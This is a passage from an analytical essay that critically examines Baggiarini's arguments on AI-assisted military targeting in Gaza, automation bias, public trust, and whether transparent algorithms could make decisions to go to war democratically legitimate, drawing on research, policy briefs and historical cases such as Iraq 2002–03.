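Later evidence about Gaza as a whole is hard to reconcile with the IDF's promise of minimal harm. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May, when the Gaza health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. These figures would mean that 17 percent of the dead were known fighters, though the real share of fighters could be higher because the database left out those Israel couldn't name. The IDF disputed the figures. In January 2026, Israeli media reported that the military now accepted the ministry's overall count, by then about 70,000.

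None of this isolates the effect of AI. Sylvia argues that the IDF had precise weapons, dense surveillance and lawyers who had to approve every target, so most of the civilian deaths from its air strikes were intentional and accounted for. If he is right, removing Habsora might have slowed the bombing without changing how many deaths commanders would tolerate. Baggiarini's broader interest in who justifies violence, and how, fits this evidence better than her demand to separate machine learning from targeting.

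### Deference to machines

Human approval is supposed to catch a program's errors, but Baggiarini thinks AI may strengthen people's tendency to trust suggestions from machines. She finds it telling that the IDF named its system after the infallible word of God. Mimran, who knows the work firsthand, told NPR that officers under pressure may decide it is easier to "flow with the machine".

In the invented town, the program wrongly flagged 980 civilians. If reviewers kept all 180 combatants on the list and caught nine in ten of the mistakes, 98 civilians would remain and about 65 percent of the people listed would be combatants. If they caught only one in ten, 882 civilians would remain and 17 percent would be combatants. An army could describe both procedures as having a human in the loop, though the second would leave the list hardly more accurate than no review.

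*From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021) reports interviews with 17 Australian Army officers about working with autonomous systems. Some worried that a commander who overruled a computer might later have to explain to a court why he thought he knew better. Deferring to the computer for that reason would be more calculated than automation bias, and telling officers to pay attention wouldn't prevent it.

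But soldiers don't always defer. Neads and colleagues also describe a British exercise in which a new digital system showed some friendly units in the wrong place. The staff could see the error, so they stopped trusting the system. They began checking every position by radio and eventually went back to paper maps. Targeting rarely gives such clear feedback. After a strike, the reviewers may never learn who was in the house, so they can keep trusting a program that is often wrong.

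Armies can design their systems to guard against this. Neads and colleagues suggest software that gives officers information instead of a recommended option. The IDF has said it wants Habsora's recommendation to match a human analyst's completely before a strike. This would be a good safeguard, but only if the analyst reached a conclusion before seeing Habsora's. Sylvia points out that the IDF hasn't explained what happens when the two disagree.

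### Two kinds of trust

An officer trusts a targeting program when she relies on its output. Citizens trust a military when they believe that it will use force for good reasons and tell them the truth about it. Testing can help the officer trust the program to the right degree. Branka Marijan calls for such calibrated trust in *Trust by Design*, since too much trust leads people to rely on AI when they shouldn't. Good test results do much less to build citizens' trust in the military, since their doubts may have nothing to do with the program.

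The trust that the Australian Army seeks in its strategy is mostly users' confidence that a system will work as intended, including when the network fails. The strategy presents human-machine teaming as a way for a small army to gain "mass", or fighting power, without recruiting many more people. It cites plans to spend A$7–11 billion on uncrewed platforms for the army's brigades.

In *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), published in *Critical Military Studies*, Sian Troath argues that this kind of language has a political effect. She found that American, British and Australian defence documents tend to assume that future systems will be trustworthy and that adversaries will care less about ethics. She argues that when officials concentrate on building a trustworthy weapon, they sideline the question of whom they will use it against and why.

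The Army's strategy fits this description fairly well, except that it acknowledges the concern that governments may be more willing to go to war when fewer of their own people have to fight. This concern is close to Baggiarini's argument about drones. In response, the Army says it will keep contributing to government policy. Troath also says that she has not shown how the language of trust affects military practice, so her article is better evidence of what defence documents leave out than of any decision that resulted.

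Baggiarini writes that citizens' trust in governments, institutions and militaries is eroding, and that it needs to be restored if these bodies plan to use AI widely. But it is hard to say whose trust should count. In late 2023, more than eight in ten Jewish Israelis told the Israel Democracy Institute that they trusted the IDF, so Israel would have passed a test of public trust while its bombing was at its heaviest. The people in Gaza had the most to lose from a mistake, and no Israeli poll would have recorded whether they trusted the system. A military's record of investigating and admitting its errors would be a better test than public trust.

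Hype makes both kinds of trust harder to judge. In a dissertation footnote on manned-unmanned teaming, Baggiarini warns against exaggerated claims about drones, and officers gave Neads and colleagues a similar warning about AI. One complained that people treat AI as the answer to all their problems without understanding its limits. Critics can exaggerate too. The headline of Baggiarini's own article states as fact that Israel's AI can produce 100 targets a day, but the claim came from a former IDF chief describing his own army's system.

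### How long to keep them separate

Baggiarini's conclusion begins with "until then", so she is calling for a pause, to last until critical analysis of these technologies helps to ensure that military violence is a last resort. She pairs this with the need to restore trust. But some of her reasons would still apply after the pause. If people will always dispute who counts as a combatant, targeting software will have the same problem whether or not people trust the government using it. That argument supports a lasting ban on programs that nominate people as targets. Her arguments about haste and deference support conditions that an army could meet, such as a minimum review time and an analyst who works independently of the machine.

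She also wrote that the world's armies were heading in the opposite direction, and they have continued to do so. According to an essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the United States used AI to help identify targets across its strikes on Iran in early 2026. Britain's 2025 defence review recommended investing in AI and autonomy to make the armed forces "ten times more lethal". Schwarz criticises the review in *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode cites reports that Ukraine uses loitering munitions that need no human approval in the last stage of an attack.

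## Why does she doubt that transparent algorithms would make decisions on war legitimate?

In *Algorithmic war and the dangers of in-visibility, anonymity, and fragmentation*, an article for the *Australian Journal of International Affairs*, Baggiarini (2024) moves from targeting software, which is used in a war already under way, to the decision to go to war. She expects AI to inform future decisions to start wars and thinks it will probably undermine their democratic legitimacy, meaning citizens' reasons to accept a decision as properly made in their name even if they disagree with it. She argues that more transparent algorithms wouldn't fix this because governments and militaries also conceal things by how they use the technology.

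### From the battlefield to the war room

Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at ANU, led the research project behind the article. The Department of Defence funded the project and also funds Baggiarini's work on deterrence. Erskine and Steven Miller of Harvard held a workshop in Canberra in June 2023 and another in July 2024. Most research on military AI deals with how states fight, but in *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), Erskine and Miller asked what happens when AI influences whether states fight. They consider this influence inevitable because AI already informs so many other decisions and governments fear falling behind their adversaries.

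A government might automate part of its self-defence, for instance by having software respond to a cyberattack before any official has seen it. It might also use decision-support systems to predict an adversary's next move or recommend a response. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, cite reports that American contractors have already tested programs that predict attacks. Intelligence agencies also use AI to collect and sort the information that ends up in leaders' briefings.

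One of the four "complications" the project examined is that machines may displace human judgement, which could upset deterrence. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, imagines an underwater drone that can't understand a warning shot. A human captain might take the shot as a chance to turn back, but the drone might treat it as an attack. Baggiarini raised a similar worry about signalling in The Conversation. Her own deterrence project has apparently not produced a publication yet.

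Leaders may also defer to computers, as targeting officers sometimes do, and AI may disrupt the chains of command and review through which a state makes decisions. Baggiarini works on the remaining complication, opacity. A machine learning system adjusts a huge set of numbers until its outputs fit the training examples, rather than following rules written by its developers, so even they may be unable to explain why it puts the chance of an invasion at 80 percent. A government that relied on this forecast might be unable to defend its decision to go to war, or even fully understand it. Erskine and Miller think the government could then lose legitimacy at home and abroad, and that it could be hard to hold anyone accountable if the war proved illegal.

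The obvious remedy is to build systems that people can inspect. Baggiarini calls this desire "misguided".

### What an open algorithm could still hide

Her argument depends on the idea of "algorithmic reason", a phrase she borrows from Aradau and Blanke's *Algorithmic Reason* (2022). It refers to the belief that processing data yields more precise knowledge and better decisions, and to the practices built on that belief. Aradau and Blanke are interested in a way of governing that many programs share, using "government" in Foucault's broad sense of shaping how people behave. If that is the right thing to study, publishing how one program works explains little of it.

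Baggiarini starts from the puzzle that people call machine learning a black box, yet militaries use it to see more than they could before. She answers that algorithmic reason exposes some things while it "naturally conceals" others, through practices of in-visibility, anonymity and fragmentation. Her abstract doesn't define these three practices, so the examples below are not hers.

The hyphen in "in-visibility" suggests that seeing and not seeing go together. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq had stepped up activity at suspected chemical weapons sites, partly because satellite images showed more trucks there. A presidential commission later pointed out that the United States had also begun photographing the sites more often. If a truck is at a site one day in five, ten photographs a month would show it about twice and fifty would show it about ten times, although nothing at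 the site had changed. A completely transparent program for counting trucks could still report five times as many sightings, and somebody would have to ask how often the photographs were taken to catch the mistake.

Anonymity means it is hard to identify the people behind a decision. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), the project's collection of policy briefs, includes one by Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Mitja Sienknecht on "integrators", the people who fit a system into an organisation. They are neither its developers nor its users, and others often don't know they exist. An integrator might decide that a forecast of attack should reach the prime minister's office once its probability passes 30 percent, when they could just as easily have chosen 60. That setting could affect a crisis more than anything inside the model, but inspecting the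 model wouldn't reveal who chose it or why.

Fragmentation divides the work so much that nobody sees the whole. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and Erskine and Miller think these organisations will probably develop their own AI systems. A president could then receive competing forecasts, or a single one that averages them. If three agencies put the chance of an attack at 80, 50 and 20 percent, a summary might call it "about even" and hide how much they disagree. That summary would mislead the president even if each agency's algorithm were open to inspection.

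So Baggiarini is right that opening the black box can miss the problem. A case from civil aviation supports her even more directly. In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Carnegie Endowment cites the crash as an example of a system responding to faulty data. The software followed fairly simple rules that Boeing's engineers understood, but it was a black box to the crew because Boeing had decided to leave it out of the pilots' manuals.

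But the same crash counts against the word "misguided", because a page in the manual might have saved the aircraft. "Naturally" also seems too strong, since Boeing could have told the pilots. Similarly, an intelligence agency can log its photography schedule, and a ministry can record who set a threshold. If the concealment comes from political and organisational practices, as Baggiarini argues, people can change those practices.

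### From concealment to illegitimacy

Baggiarini's conclusion needs a further step, since a government can hide something about a decision without making the decision illegitimate. That step might be that citizens and their representatives need to be able to challenge the government's reasons before a war, and to know afterwards whom to blame if the reasons were bad. They can't challenge a forecast if its weak points are hidden, or blame officials they can't identify. If AI makes it harder to challenge reasons and assign blame, a government can take a country to war with less resistance.

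Her conference paper, *Through a Glass, Darkly*, argues that democratic norms "require multiplicity and struggle" and warns that bringing AI into every level of war risks "technological authoritarianism". She also says the three practices already define how the United States makes war. American "signature strikes" fit this description, because drone crews fired at people whose names they did not know but whose behaviour resembled that of militants.

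The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) similarly argues that, in government generally, algorithms could remove the friction the US Constitution relies on, which comes from officials who disagree with one another and can resist an order. An analyst's refusal to sign an assessment she thinks is wrong may alert a minister or a journalist, and the minister loses that warning if a program replaces her.

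Fragmentation can also protect disagreement, which creates some tension in Baggiarini's argument. In the American intelligence estimate of October 2002, the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, and specialists at the Department of Energy thought that Iraq's aluminium tubes were probably not for enriching uranium. Both were right. The public version mentioned only that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, without naming their agencies. Having separate agencies had produced the better answer, and the harm came from hiding how deeply they disagreed. Eighteen agencies with rival AI systems could be good for democracy if legislators saw where the systems differed.

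"Legitimacy" is also often used loosely. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often use the word without engaging with the political philosophy of legitimacy. Baggiarini's own brief in the 2025 collection is open to this criticism, because it recommends ways to increase "the perception of democratic legitimacy". Perceived legitimacy is a poor goal. Congress authorised the invasion of Iraq by large majorities, and about seven in ten Americans supported it when it began, although the main argument for it was about weapons that Iraq didn't have.

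Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, offers a better way to make the connection. The philosopher John Danaher argued that "algocracy", or rule by algorithms, is illegitimate because people can't understand how the algorithms reach their decisions. Volkov replies that this opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards the public. He adds that algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards for human rulers apply to them with less force.

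The first part of this reply supports Baggiarini's argument. If opacity matters because of its effect on the public, readable code won't be enough where a government still withholds its reasons. The second part is less relevant to her subject. Ministers who use decision-support systems still choose whether to go to war, and they still owe the public an explanation. Saying that the system recommended war doesn't explain their choice, even if everybody can inspect the system.

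### Secrecy before AI

Governments concealed the reasons for wars long before they had machine learning. In August 1964, Congress authorized President Johnson to use force in Vietnam after he reported two attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. The second attack almost certainly never happened. In March 2003, the British cabinet agreed to invade Iraq without seeing the attorney general's full written advice on whether the war was legal.

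Legislatures often have little say either. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the parliaments of France, Britain and the United States in practice lack the right to approve military missions in advance, and it calls parliaments' uneven role across countries a "democratic deficit". An Australian government can also go to war without a vote in parliament. This makes it harder to say how much legitimacy AI would take away. If a prime minister can already send troops abroad after meeting privately with a few colleagues, consulting an AI forecast as well may change very little.

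AI could still add something new to this secrecy. Deeks calls it the "double black box", in which officials hide from the public a system whose workings are obscure even to them. With older secrets, somebody in the government usually knew the reasons, and investigators could find them out later. The Chilcot inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war reported thirteen years after the invasion, but it could read the memos and question the people who wrote them. It found that the government had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. A future inquiry might find only that ministers accepted a forecast nobody could explain.

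However, records could also improve. Software can automatically save every input, output and change of settings, whereas a private conversation between ministers leaves no automatic record. Whether a future inquiry has more or less evidence would depend largely on whether the law requires governments to keep these logs and hand them over.

### Audits, records and reasons

Partial transparency could therefore be quite useful, even if Baggiarini is right about its limits. Suppose a program has warned 50 times, with 80 percent confidence each time, that a border post would be attacked within a month. About 40 of those attacks should have happened. If only ten did, auditors would know that the program was badly overconfident without understanding how it works. They couldn't easily run this test on forecasts of full-scale war, because such wars are too rare, but they could check the smaller judgements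 that a forecast relies on, such as whether the program can tell a missile launcher from a fuel truck.

Two other researchers on the project also look beyond technical transparency, but they are more hopeful than Baggiarini. Osonde Osoba writes that technical explanations of opaque systems "will not solve accountability concerns", and he proposes a minimal set of governance standards for military organisations that use AI. Sarah Logan looks to the rules of evidence in international criminal law, which allow courts to establish a commander's responsibility without a written order, by inferring what he knew and did from other evidence. She thinks a similar approach could hold leaders to account for a war even when the records are incomplete and nobody can fully explain the AI.

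The policy collection Erskine put together for the Department of Defence in August 2025 contains practical proposals of this kind. It lists 22 researchers, including Baggiarini, but each brief has its own authors, so she hasn't necessarily endorsed the others. Deeks recommends that contractors give the department a clear view of their data, training methods and systems' limits, and that the department be open about its reviews of AI errors. Sienknecht proposes an oversight body that would include civil society members. The sociologist Jenny Davis would prohibit automated decisions to use force and put experts in charge of interpreting AI outputs. Erskine wants governments to state explicitly that responsibility for going to war stays with political and military leaders and with legislatures.

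Baggiarini's brief is milder than her article. It accepts that transparency is part of democratic legitimacy, and asks that "social and political forms of transparency" accompany the technical kind. It also calls on the Australian Defence Force to strengthen its commitment to international law, and recommends diplomacy to counter militarisation. Asking for both kinds of transparency is better than calling the demand for transparency misguided, since a government can open both its algorithms and its decisions to scrutiny. But the brief adds "to the extent possible", which gives a government an easy excuse, and doesn't specify what social and political transparency would require. A useful minimum might be to publish the legal advice and the main dissenting assessments, with secret sources removed, before parliament votes.

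Erskine also submitted an abridged version, with the same brief by Baggiarini, to the UN Secretary-General, who had asked for views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. His June 2025 report summarised the recommendations. Erskine and Miller's 2026 introduction opens the project's second special issue, and Baggiarini wrote none of the 13 other articles. At the July 2024 workshop, she had presented a paper, *A King above the Law*, on "autocratic intelligence" and democratic legitimacy in war.

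The second special issue also includes the philosopher Karina Vold's case for AI in the war room. She suggests that decision-support systems could help commanders narrow down their options, picture how a conflict might unfold and make fewer mistakes when exhausted. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, who contributed to the first issue, think AI could even help leaders in a nuclear crisis recognise that an adversary is acting out of fear. These benefits are unproven, but they deserve weight because better advice might prevent an unnecessary war. For example, a program that compared the number of truck sightings with the number of photographs could have weakened part of the case against Iraq in 2002.

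Baggiarini could reply that officials who want a war will ignore a program that gets in the way. In that case, a legislature would need to see the problems the program flags as well as the government's case, and have time to discuss both. Osoba warns that slow oversight could weaken deterrence, because an adversary might exploit the delay. This concern is serious when missiles are already in the air, but much less so when a government has spent months preparing an invasion, as the United States and Britain had before March 2003.
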